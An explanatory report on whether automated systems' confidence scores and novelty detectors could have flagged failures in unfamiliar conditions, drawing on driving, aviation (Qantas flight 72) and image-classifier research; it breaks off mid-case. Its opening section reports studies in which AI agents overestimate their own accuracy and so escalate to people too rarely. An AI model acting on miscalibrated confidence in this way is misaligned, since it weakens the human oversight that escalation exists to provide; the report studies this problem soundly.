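# Could a system's own confidence have flagged its failures in novel conditions? Evidence from aviation, driving, medicine and forecasting

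## What it means to say a failure could have been flagged

Designers build automated systems to fly aircraft, steer cars, read medical scans and forecast demand under the conditions they expect. In other conditions, these systems sometimes fail, often without any alert. One common safeguard is escalation, in which the system stops or passes the decision to a person or a safer fallback whenever its confidence is low. This safeguard works only if the system's confidence is low when it is about to fail. Accident investigations, clinical studies and forecasting archives hold enough evidence to determine, for some cases, whether it was.

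The answer matters more now that AI agents (programs that use a language model to take actions, such as running code) work this way too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic regards such stops as an important form of oversight, but concedes that Claude "may not be stopping at the right moments". *LEASH* (2026) describes a stricter scheme for agents that operate a computer, in which a weaker agent hands over its task if an uncertainty score passes a threshold, either before it starts or at any later step.

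### The rule behind escalation

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) expresses the logic as a cost comparison. An agent makes a prediction and estimates the probability p that it is right. It can then escalate to a person, at a labour cost L, or act on the prediction, at a higher cost E if the prediction is wrong. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × E, so escalating costs less whenever p is below 1 − L/E. If a mistake costs four times as much as asking, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is under 75%.

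All of this assumes that p is accurate. If the agent consistently overestimates its chance of being right by 20 points, the same rule makes it ask only when its true chance is under 55%, so it acts alone between 55% and 75%, where it should ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals, and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The estimate was too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimate was close on average (80%, against an actual 78%), but its errors in single conditions ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. A model can therefore estimate its accuracy well on average and still misjudge it in a novel condition.

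A constant overestimate does less harm in *LEASH*, whose thresholds use only the ranking of the scores. But failures must still score as more uncertain than successes, a property known as discrimination. Early results for agents are not encouraging on either overestimation or discrimination. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that, for coding tasks that failed, 62% of agents' predictions put the chance of success at 70% or more.

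### The terms, and three possible answers

Suppose someone picking wild garlic photographs a leaf, and a plant identification app on their phone answers "wild garlic, 97%". The 97% is the app's confidence, its estimate of how likely its current output is to be right. Confidence can also be implied, because many systems show no number and just continue operating. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the app is well calibrated, about 97 of every 100 answers it gives at 97% are correct.

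A novel, or out-of-distribution, input comes from conditions that the training or design data did not cover, such as a photograph taken by torchlight when every training picture was taken in daylight. If a plant-identification app declines to answer and sends the user to a botanist, it has escalated. If it would have named the plant correctly, the escalation was a false alarm. A silent failure is a wrong output given with high confidence and no alert. For example, the app might answer "wild garlic, 97%" when the leaf belongs to lily of the valley, a poisonous plant that looks much like wild garlic before it flowers.

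For any such error there are three possible answers to the question of what could have flagged it.

- Low confidence. The app in fact answered "wild garlic, 52%", and a threshold on its own confidence would have caught the mistake.
- Detectable novelty. The app answered 97%, but the photograph came from torchlight, and a novelty detector (a separate check that scores how unlike the training data an input is) would have picked it out.
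- Neither. The app answered 97% about an ordinary daylight photograph, much like thousands in its training data.

The first two can occur together, as when the torchlight picture also lowers the confidence to 52%, but they need separate treatment because they support different safeguards. Low confidence before failures is evidence for letting a system's own confidence trigger a request for help. If the conditions were novel but confidence was high, someone has to build and maintain a second device. When neither signal was present, only something outside the app would have helped, such as a botanist looking on or a rule against ever eating a plant based on an app's identification.

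Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that novelty and error are different, since a model can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. They took an image classifier that was right on 93.7% of ordinary test pictures and increased the pictures' brightness in steps. Accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Nobody can say at which step the pictures became novel, and a detector that rejected everything at the first step would have discarded about four correct answers for each wrong one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on aircraft that land by camera, takes the same view and treats novelty detection as at best a rough proxy for error.

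Whether a failure counts as "neither" also depends on which detectors people have thought of. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) considers runway images that look valid and yield a confident output, even though the network's internal features for the things it normally relies on did not activate. It proposes checking for those features directly and discarding the output if they are missing. If such checks work, some failures that now look unflaggable will turn out to have carried a signal.

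### Recorded and reconstructed signals

A recorded signal is a warning sign that the system computed at the time. A reconstructed signal is one that nobody computed then but that the system could have computed from the data it had.

The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 provides examples of both recorded and reconstructed signals. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Vehicle Automation Report* lists, moment by moment, how the driving software labelled the pedestrian and where it predicted she would go. Those labels are recorded signals. The number of times the label changed is a reconstructed signal, because the car held all the data needed to count the changes but the NTSB describes no component that counted them.

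Reconstructed signals deserve more suspicion than recorded ones, because an analyst who knows the second at which a car crashed can search dozens of logged quantities for one that jumped shortly before, and will probably find one. This is harder to do with a recorded signal, since someone defined it in advance. An analyst using a reconstructed signal can partly make up for this by fixing the detector before looking at the failure, then also running it over long stretches of uneventful operation.

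### Four tests

A signal can exist even when no one could have prevented the failure, so judging whether a failure "could have been flagged" requires answering four questions.

1. Did the signal exist, or could the system have computed it from data it then had? Evidence that investigators gathered afterwards does not count, and neither does a check that relies on a diagnosis doctors confirmed a month later.
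2. Did it stand out from ordinary operation? A reading that turns up fifty times on a normal day is no warning the fifty-first time. Uber's engineers worried enough about false alarms that they made the software hold back planned emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard again or the operator took over.
3. Did it leave enough warning time, meaning the interval between the first usable signal and the last moment at which acting on it would have helped? The answer depends on who has to act. Half a second may be plenty for an automatic brake and worthless to a person who is looking elsewhere. The Uber system gave its operator an early alert before it reached the edge of its mapped area, but after a sudden sensor fault the alert and the handover came at the same instant.
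4. Was there anyone or anything to act on it? According to the NTSB's final report on the crash, one operator sat in the car with the job of intervening in emergencies, and the manufacturer's own collision-avoidance system was inactive because it was designed to switch off during such tests.

The claim fails if any one test fails, but the remedy depends on which one. A better detector is needed if the signal never stood out, but it would have changed nothing if the signal was clear and early and nobody was in a position to respond.

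### How hindsight distorts the evidence

Anyone applying these tests already knows the outcome, and that knowledge affects the second test most. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, measured this effect. Students in Israel read a description of about 150 words of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between British and Gurkha forces in Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. One group was not told which outcome had occurred. Each of four other groups read an added sentence saying that a different outcome had occurred, so three of the four were given a false one. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome.

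Being told an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. When Fischhoff asked another group to answer as if they did not know the outcome, their estimates were still 9.2 points higher. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed relevant. On a seven-point scale, students who knew no outcome rated the relevance of the remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 4.28, while those told of a British victory rated it at 5.78. The effect on relevance is the more worrying one for accident analysis, where much of the work is deciding which log entry was the warning.

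FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication of the experiment and two failures. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Another study, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, also found higher estimates under hindsight instructions (60.66% against 49.54%), but its participants could lower their estimates when asked to switch to foresight, which Fischhoff's could barely do. The bias is probably real, but its size and how easily people can correct it seem to depend on how the experimenter asks the question.

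Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, came closer to the question of whether someone should have acted on a warning. They had 76 Stanford students consider a city that could pay $100,000 a year for a bridge operator to prevent a flood that would cost $1,000,000. By the same reasoning as the escalation rule, the operator is worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood exceeds 10%. Of the students who judged before any flood, 24% would have hired the operator. Of those who heard essentially the same evidence in a trial after a flood, 57% held the city liable for not hiring one. A judge's instruction to imagine other outcomes made no measurable difference. The sample is small, and a trial invites blame in a way that a planning meeting does not, but the gap between the two groups is large enough to take seriously.

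The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand's *traps for investigators* treats the phrase "the pilot should have" as a sign of hindsight bias, because it leaves out why the action made sense given the information available. The same criticism applies to saying "the software should have known".

### Which failures leave a usable record

People scrutinise lucky escapes much less than crashes. In an experiment by Walmsley and Gilbey, summarised by the British Psychological Society, pilots judged other pilots' decisions to fly more harshly when the flight ended in disaster, even though the information available before take-off was identical. People therefore tend to judge a decision as good if it happens to end well, and a warning sign found after a crash may also have appeared before hundreds of safe flights that nobody examined.

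Even a thorough investigation can omit the system's confidence values, which matter most here. The NTSB's published timeline of the Tempe crash gives labels, predicted paths and speeds, and notes that the system reported no sensor or system failures on that trip, but it includes no confidence values. Their absence does not show that confidence was high. In cases like this, the first of the three answers has to stay open unless other evidence can substitute for the missing values.

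To go through the four tests, a failure in aviation, driving, medicine or forecasting needs a detailed enough official or scholarly record and must have happened under some unusual condition. Both requirements skew the sample. Requiring an unusual condition favours detectable novelty and leaves out many errors on ordinary inputs, where the answer would more often be "neither". Starting from failures skews the sample the other way, against self-triggered escalation, because there is usually no accident to investigate when a system's confidence drops, a person takes over and nothing goes wrong. Companies also keep many logs private, and the fullest public investigations tend to follow deaths. The number of cases under each answer is therefore a poor guide to how common each kind of failure is. Estimating rates requires studies that run a detector over large numbers of inputs, including the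 ones the system got right.

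## What confidence scores and novelty detectors measure, and what they miss

Machine-learning researchers have run many studies of that kind, mostly on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The researchers compute warning signals mainly from a classifier's final outputs, disagreement among several classifiers, or the distance between an input and the training data.

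### From raw scores to a confidence

A neural-network classifier converts a picture into a long list of numbers, called features, that summarise its content. The last layer then combines the features into one raw score (or logit) for each class. For K classes with raw scores z₁ to z_K, the softmax formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

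Suppose the plant app's raw scores are 3 for wild garlic, 1 for lily of the valley and 0 for lords-and-ladies. The exponentials of these scores are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8, so wild garlic's share is 20.1/23.8, or 84%. The largest share is called the maximum-probability score, and is usually what people mean by a classifier's confidence.

The formula divides 100% among the three plants even if someone photographs a bicycle, because it has no share for "none of these". The shares also depend only on the gaps between the raw scores. Scores of −7, −9 and −10 give the same 84% as 3, 1 and 0, even though the lower scores might mean that the picture resembles none of the plants.

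Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested how well this score works as a warning. The raw score was a poor one. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 86% on the digits it got wrong and 91% on random noise. But its correct answers tended to score higher still, so ranking inputs by score helped separate correct answers from errors and noise.

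The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of another. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured 0.97 for right answers against wrong ones on the digits, and 0.87 on a harder set of small photographs in 100 classes. For digits against noise, it was 0.90. Interpreting an AUROC requires knowing which two groups it compares, because a score can detect errors well and novelty badly, or the reverse.

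Slight novelty was harder to detect. A program trained on the *Wall Street Journal* to label parts of speech separated newspaper words from words in tweets with an AUROC of 0.80. For words from blogs, which are closer to newspaper style, the AUROC was 0.61, and the program's average confidence on them was 93%.

### Why confidence can rise with strangeness

With two classes, softmax reduces to 1/(1 + exp(−s)), where s is the gap between the two raw scores. A logistic model might tell two plant species apart by leaf length alone, with s equal to the number of centimetres by which a leaf exceeds the midpoint between the species. A leaf 2 cm over the midpoint gives s = 2 and a confidence of 88%. A leaf 10 cm over gives s = 10 and a confidence above 99.99%, even if neither species has ever grown a leaf that long, because the model's confidence depends only on the leaf's distance from the midpoint.

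Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the same thing happens in a large family of deep networks. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. A network built from them divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying an input by ever larger numbers eventually moves it into a region it never leaves. From then on, the gaps between raw scores grow linearly with the multiplier, and the top softmax share approaches 100%. This holds for almost every starting input, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical weights in that region. Dividing all the raw scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, does not prevent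 this, because the gaps still grow without limit.

The theorem does not directly cover photographs, because a pixel's brightness has a maximum. It applies better to inputs with no upper limit, such as sales figures. There are also ways to fix the overconfidence. Hein and colleagues trained networks to spread their probability evenly over all classes when shown noise, which lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated kinds of picture. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitably designed extra class prevents the extreme confidence, and that in ReLU networks this class comes to dominate far from the training data. But these guarantees apply only to inputs very far from the training data, so they don't cover mistaking lily of the valley for wild garlic, since the two plants look similar.

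### Disagreement among several models

An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same task from different random starting points. They all fit the training data but can differ on other inputs, so disagreement about an input may indicate that the training data didn't determine the answer for it.

To isolate the disagreement, researchers use entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. With two classes, entropy is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even split. The entropy of the ensemble's average prediction then breaks into two parts:

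total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the individual models + disagreement between them

Suppose two models both output 50/50 for a question with two possible answers. Their average is also 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and all of that uncertainty is already present in each model's own output. This could happen with an image of a leaf too blurred for anyone to identify. Now suppose one model outputs 99/1 and the other 1/99. The average is still 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each output alone has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. The other 0.92 bits come from disagreement between the models, so their training evidently did not settle which answer is right.

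### Distance from the training data

A distance score skips the probabilities and works on the features. The best-known version comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They ran the training pictures through a finished classifier, computed the average features μ_c of each class c, and computed a matrix Σ that records how much the features usually vary, and vary together, around those averages. A new input x with features f(x) gets the score

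M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The expression without its minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the input lies from a class average relative to the usual variation. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 in the first adds 25 to the squared distance, while a deviation of 5 in the second adds only 0.25. The score M uses the distance to the nearest class, and a strongly negative M marks the input as novel.

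Lee and colleagues showed pictures of house numbers to a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. With each threshold set to accept 95% of the animal and vehicle pictures, the maximum-probability score detected 32% of the house numbers and the plain distance score detected 55%. A version of the distance score that slightly altered each input and combined distances from several layers detected 96%. This was a fairly easy test, though, because house numbers look nothing like animals or vehicles.

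### A known label or a different source

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that these scores are all substitutes for measuring whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Softmax and ensemble scores measure how unclear it is which known label fits, while distance scores measure whether the input's features are unusual. Training a classifier doesn't require it to represent whether an input comes from a different source.

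In their simplest demonstration, Li and colleagues took a network trained to sort photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to learn any feature that separates cats from dogs, and when they plotted the features, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, even though a person would easily see that the dogs didn't belong.

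A network trained on only three classes is easy to fault, so Li and colleagues also examined four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each network they trained an "oracle", a simple linear classifier, on the network's features for pictures labelled as ordinary or novel. Real detectors lack that advantage, because their designers do not know in advance what kinds of novel input will occur. On the harder collections of novel pictures even the oracle made mistakes, which Li and colleagues count as irreducible error for any method that uses those features. "Irreducible" is a little too strong, since a more flexible oracle might separate pictures that a linear one cannot, but the finding that the features lack some of the needed information is convincing.

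A larger part of the shortfall came from which directions in feature space the Mahalanobis score used. Limiting the score to the directions that best exposed a given novel collection raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. Those directions did not generalize to other collections. In one network, the choice that helped most with one collection made the score worse at detecting two others. A detector's designers would therefore have to know what kind of novelty to expect before they could choose the right features.

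Softmax scores were also unreliable signs of novelty. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is right and the network's uncertainty is high even though the pictures are ordinary. Scores based on uncertainty separated these pictures from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the 1,000 classes, produced the same confidence as familiar pictures. Across 14 networks, thresholds on these scores that accepted 95% of ordinary pictures also accepted more than 60% of novel ones on average.

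A test on language supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. A model that was 96% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another treated more than 95% of examples from a different collection as ordinary. Those examples pose the same kind of problem, so the model may well have answered many of them correctly, and flagging those would have produced false alarms.

#### Why ensembles and larger models leave the error in place

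Ensembles can miss novel inputs because disagreement among their models reflects how much the training data leaves uncertain about the right model. As the data grows, the models' predictions converge on novel inputs as well as familiar ones. With unlimited data about airplanes, cats and trucks, every model in the ensemble could agree that a dog is a cat. Li and colleagues illustrated this with a single layer that had a probability distribution over its weights, which is mathematically related to an ensemble. The more examples of the known classes it received, the worse it became at detecting novel ones, until it did little better than one ordinary model.

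Novelty detection improves slowly with scale. Larger networks trained on more varied pictures learn more features, some of which happen to separate novel inputs from familiar ones. But the largest network tested, trained on pictures from across the internet, still had more than 5% irreducible error on a hard collection of novel pictures, and the best available detector's error was well above that minimum.

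They also gave a network that classified keyboards and porcupines a third class, "other", trained on pictures of cups and skyscrapers. The network recognised bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. An extra class can prevent overconfidence on inputs very far from the training data but still miss unfamiliar inputs that resemble a known class.

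### What the detectors do catch

Novelty detectors can still be useful. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on 56 networks that shared the same design and training data but had learned by different methods. A detector based on the nearest training examples required no retraining of the network and reached an AUROC of about 0.88 on novel pictures, which ranged from near relatives of the known classes to handwritten digits.

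The kind of novelty accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular pairing of detector and training method accounted for another 21%, far more than either the detector or the training method alone. Several detectors did best, or nearly so, on the standard network on which researchers had probably developed them. In Krumpl and colleagues' comparison, detection improved with classifier accuracy up to the level of the standard network and then declined slightly. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) found that newer releases in a popular library of ready-made networks classify more accurately but detect novelty significantly worse. An engineer who updates a classifier therefore needs to test its detector again.

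Results vary just as much with the test. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, took one strong classifier and chose the best of 21 detectors separately for each of 11 existing collections of novel pictures. With 95% of ordinary pictures accepted, the share of novel pictures wrongly accepted ranged from 1.2% for a set of plants to 48.2% for the hardest set. They then built a harder test from 655 ImageNet pictures that carry a known label but show something else, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) labelled as an electric ray. On this test, the best detector missed 65%.

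Some classifiers in the same study compare a picture with written names, and a detector can give them extra names for things outside the known classes. The best of these systems missed 51% of the novel pictures when a language model suggested the extra names, but 6% when it had the correct names of the novel objects. Its features could separate nearly all the pictures once someone supplied the right names, which fits Li and colleagues' claim that detectors are limited by a lack of information about what to look for.

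Published scores can be too low as well as too high. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated a detector for unfamiliar documents that had an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The network had been trained on the supposedly novel class, so the detector was right to treat it as familiar. After he removed that class from training, the AUROC rose to 0.911. But across his 19 corrected tests, detectors still did worse than a classifier trained with the correct labels.

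More often, the error makes the detector look better than it is. Many tests let researchers fit a detector on half of a novel collection and score it on the other half. Lee and colleagues' combined distance score, for example, used weights fitted this way. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) compared that practice with fitting a detector on some collections and scoring it on another it had never seen, which is closer to real use. For one simple fitted detector on ImageNet networks, AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.917. On a smaller set of pictures it fell from 0.945 to 0.747, below the 0.808 of a score that involved no fitting. Much of the apparent skill lay in recognising a particular collection. Fitting should therefore be kept modest, since tuning one constant on a separate validation collection did no such harm.

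Novelty detectors can do worse on data other than photographs. *MOOD* (2026) tested them on networks that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector without access to the answers had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance.

### Ambiguity and novelty need different scores

A classifier can be wrong because an input fits two classes equally well, or because it fits none. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) separated these causes in an early experiment, reported in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*. They generated pictures that blend two classes, such as a shape that could be a 3 or an 8, and included some in training so that they would be ambiguous but not novel. To test novelty, they showed pictures of clothing to networks trained on digits, and digits to networks trained on clothing. The table shows how well three of their 16 scores separated each group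 from ordinary pictures, measured by AUROC.

| Score | Ambiguous digits | Clothing shown to digit networks | Ambiguous clothing | Digits shown to clothing networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the softmax shares | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Disagreement in an ensemble of 20 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

The Mahalanobis figures for ambiguity are well below 0.5, which means the score rated ambiguous pictures as more typical than ordinary ones. Used alone, it would detect images of clothing very well but would be worse than chance at flagging unreadable digits.

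These were simple pictures and small networks, but Krumpl and colleagues found a similar split in their far larger comparison. The maximum-probability score separated a network's right answers on familiar pictures from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85. It separated novel pictures from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.91, but from misclassified ones with only 0.68, because a low score could mean either a hard familiar picture or a novel one. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers of the network, scored about 0.90 at separating novel pictures from familiar ones, but 0.50, no better than chance, at separating wrong answers on familiar pictures from right ones.

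For accident analysis, this means that a system's confidence may have been low even if its novelty detector raised no alarm. Using both kinds of score catches more failures but produces two sets of false alarms. Adding the scores together does not reliably help. When Li and colleagues summed a softmax score and a distance score, the sum did better than either score alone for some networks and datasets but not for others.

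### From a score to an alarm

Using a score as an alarm requires a threshold λ. The system proceeds when the score S(x) is at least λ and escalates when it is lower. Raising λ catches more failures but also interrupts more cases the system would have handled correctly. AUROC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, which helps in comparing detectors, but a working system has to use one threshold.

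The threshold in most of these studies accepts 95% of ordinary inputs and flags the other 5%, which would mean 50,000 interruptions in a million ordinary decisions. A busy system needs a threshold that flags far fewer of them.

Suppose that a system makes a million decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A detector catches 90% of the failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of the successes:

- true alarms: 90% of 100 = 90
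- false alarms: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999

About one alarm in 112 is real. If each takes a person two minutes to check, checking them all takes 336 hours, and the person may become less careful after a hundred false alarms in a row. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000.

The detector in this example is also better than almost any described above. If the scores of failures and successes follow two bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of failures at a 1% false-alarm rate requires an AUROC of about 0.995. A detector with an AUROC of 0.85, like that of the maximum-probability score on ordinary mistakes, would catch only about 19 of the 100 failures at the same false-alarm rate. These figures are rough because real scores do not follow bell curves exactly, but the shape of the curves cannot account for a gap this large.

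AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how rare failures are. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned about this limitation and reported a second measure, which is roughly the share of alarms that are real, averaged over thresholds. On the handwritten digits, where 1.7% of answers were wrong, the detector with an AUROC of 0.97 scored 48% on that measure. Failures in the example above are about 170 times rarer than wrong answers were on the digits.

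Under DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's escalation rule, if only one alarm in 112 is real, checking alarms is worthwhile only when the harm from a mistake is more than 112 times the burden of a check. A missed tumour certainly meets that threshold, but a misfiled hotel booking probably doesn't.

### Making false alarms cheaper

A system that takes many readings of the same situation can group its alarms. If a car's camera takes ten pictures a second and a low sun triggers an alarm in 20 consecutive pictures, merging those alarms interrupts the driver once instead of 20 times. If false alarms always came in runs of 20, merging would reduce the 9,999 false alarms above to about 500.

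Designers can also require an alarm to persist, for example by escalating only if at least three of the last five readings are suspicious. Suppose that each reading catches a failure 90% of the time and raises a false alarm 1% of the time, independently of the others. The three-of-five rule then catches over 99% of failures that last through all five readings, and raises a false alarm in about 1 in 100,000 groups of five. This improvement depends on the errors being independent. Successive pictures of the same low sun are nearly identical, so a detector that errs on one will probably err on the next. If all five readings always agreed, the rule would be no more accurate than a single reading. Waiting also uses up warning time, half a second in the car, and isn't possible for a system that takes only one reading, such as a program reading a single X-ray.

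A system can also reduce the disruption from false alarms by responding mildly to weak alarms and strongly only to strong ones. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a second, stricter threshold that only 0.05% of successes cross would still catch 62 of the 100 failures. The system could stop or call a person for those 62 failures and about 500 false alarms, so roughly one in nine of these interventions would be justified. For the other 28 detected failures and the remaining 9,500 or so false alarms, it could respond mildly, for example by slowing down or taking another reading.

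A simple precaution is useful only if it reduces the harm. Slowing down gives a car more time to brake for whatever it has misjudged. A program that has misread an X-ray has no obvious equivalent, and rereading the same image will probably repeat the mistake.

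## Aviation: cross-checks between sensors that disagree

The flight computers on most airliners have two ways to detect that an input may be wrong. A sensor unit can attach a validity flag to its own data, and a computer that receives data from several units can compare them. These computers contain no learned model, so they cannot use a softmax score or an input's distance from training data.

On the Airbus A330, every value a unit sends carries a short status code, which is the nearest equivalent to confidence, though much cruder than a percentage. "Normal operation" means the unit has found no problem with the value. "Failure warning" means it has detected a fault in itself, and "no computed data" means it can't calculate a reliable value for some other reason. Computers ignore any value with either of the last two codes.

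Comparing sensors is like measuring disagreement within an ensemble, but the sensors are more independent than the ensemble's members. Each sensor has its own probe, wiring and electronics, so a fault in one normally leaves the others correct. A disagreement between two sensors shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is faulty. With three sensors, the two that agree can usually outvote the faulty one.

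Qantas flight 72 tested both methods in October 2008, when the A330 dived twice without any command from its pilots. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) reconstructs the flight in enough detail to show what each method caught and missed.

### How the A330 compared its three sensors

The quantity at issue was angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle gets too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. An A330 normally cruises at 2° to 3°. Three vanes on the forward fuselage measure the angle, and each feeds its own sensor unit. The air-data half of each unit calculates angle of attack, airspeed and altitude, and the inertial half tracks the aircraft's position, orientation and movement.

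The flight control computers could push the nose down by themselves if the angle of attack seemed dangerously high, so they needed protection against a false reading. In 2008 they processed the three values as follows.

1. Every 40 milliseconds, they compared each value with the median of the three. If one differed from the median by more than a set threshold for over a second, they ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
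2. In normal conditions, they used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and limited how fast that average could change.
3. If sensor 1 or 2 strayed from the median even briefly, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
4. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they took one fresh average of sensors 1 and 2, without comparing it with anything or limiting its rate of change. They then returned to normal operation.

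For most other quantities, the computers used the median, which a single wild value can't move. Angle of attack was an exception because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right, so both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same way when the aircraft slips sideways. During a test flight of the related A340 in December 1991, an earlier version of the algorithm rejected a correct left-hand sensor because the two on the right were temporarily wrong. The 1.2-second hold was part of the Airbus redesign that followed. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest that an aircraft could safely rely on an old value while manoeuvring, so the new algorithm had to take a fresh reading before it could start another hold.

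That fresh reading could lead the computers to accept a false value. If sensor 1 jumps from 2.3° to 50.6° for less than a second, the computers start a 1.2-second hold but don't reject the unit, because the spike is so short. If sensor 1 is spiking again when the hold ends, the computers accept the fresh average of (50.6 + 2.3)/2, or about 26°. The limit on the rate of change then prolongs the error by slowing the return to the true value after the spike ends.

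This is a weakness of the persistence rules described earlier, which count an alarm only if it lasts. Each spike was too short for the algorithm to mark the unit as faulty, and the algorithm did not count the spikes.

### What the faulty unit reported on Qantas 72

The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. At 12:40:26 local time, sensor unit 1 began sending false values, probably because its processor was attaching the label of one quantity to the value of another. Eight seconds later came the first recorded spike in angle of attack, from 2.1° to 50.6° and back in three successive one-second samples. Airliners do not cruise at a 50° angle of attack, but the unit's permitted range was −40° to +90°, so a check for out-of-range values would not have caught the spike.

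The unit's inertial half marked almost all of its data as invalid within seconds and triggered a fault message in the cockpit. Its air-data half sent out the angle-of-attack spikes as valid data. For about a minute it also intermittently marked altitude or airspeed as invalid, but it stopped while the spikes continued. In this report's terms, the unit signalled low confidence in its inertial data and high confidence in the air data that caused the dives.

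Units 2 and 3 worked normally throughout. The flight recorder captured 42 spikes from sensor 1 before landing and none from sensor 2. The recorder did not store sensor 3's angle, but the maintenance data showed no problem with that unit either.

The crew received many alerts, but few were informative. The autopilot disconnected within two seconds of the first false data because the units disagreed. In the two minutes before the first dive, the cockpit voice recorder captured at least 22 caution chimes, 10 stall warnings and 7 overspeed warnings, although the aircraft was neither stalling nor flying too fast. The captain himself noticed that his airspeed and altitude were fluctuating while the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady, so he rightly flew by those instead. But the crew received no message that the air-data half of unit 1 had failed, or that the flight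 controls might act on its output.

At 12:42:27 the computers moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, 10° in the nose-down direction. For about two seconds the captain's control stick had no effect. The dive threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later.

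The spacing of the spikes is inferred, because the recorder stored only one of every 16 angle-of-attack values. In Airbus simulations, two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, the second lasting at least 0.4 seconds, reproduced the elevator movements of the first dive. Reproducing the second dive required a more complicated pattern of at least four spikes. The investigators also ruled out turbulence, pilot inputs and a mechanical fault, so the explanation is well supported.

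#### Signals that went to the wrong place

At 12:40, before the first dive, all three primary flight control computers logged a problem with unit 1's data. The unit also recorded an air-data fault in the same minute, probably because a routine test of its output had failed. Both records went to the maintenance system. Airbus had classified the unit's air-data fault as one that did not need to appear in the cockpit during flight.

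In level cruise, another check normally tested the unit's air-data half by comparing angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch, which should nearly match, and reporting any difference of 0.6° or more. The check needed valid inertial data, so it could not run once the inertial half had correctly marked its own data as invalid. Even if it had run, its result would have gone only to the maintenance log.

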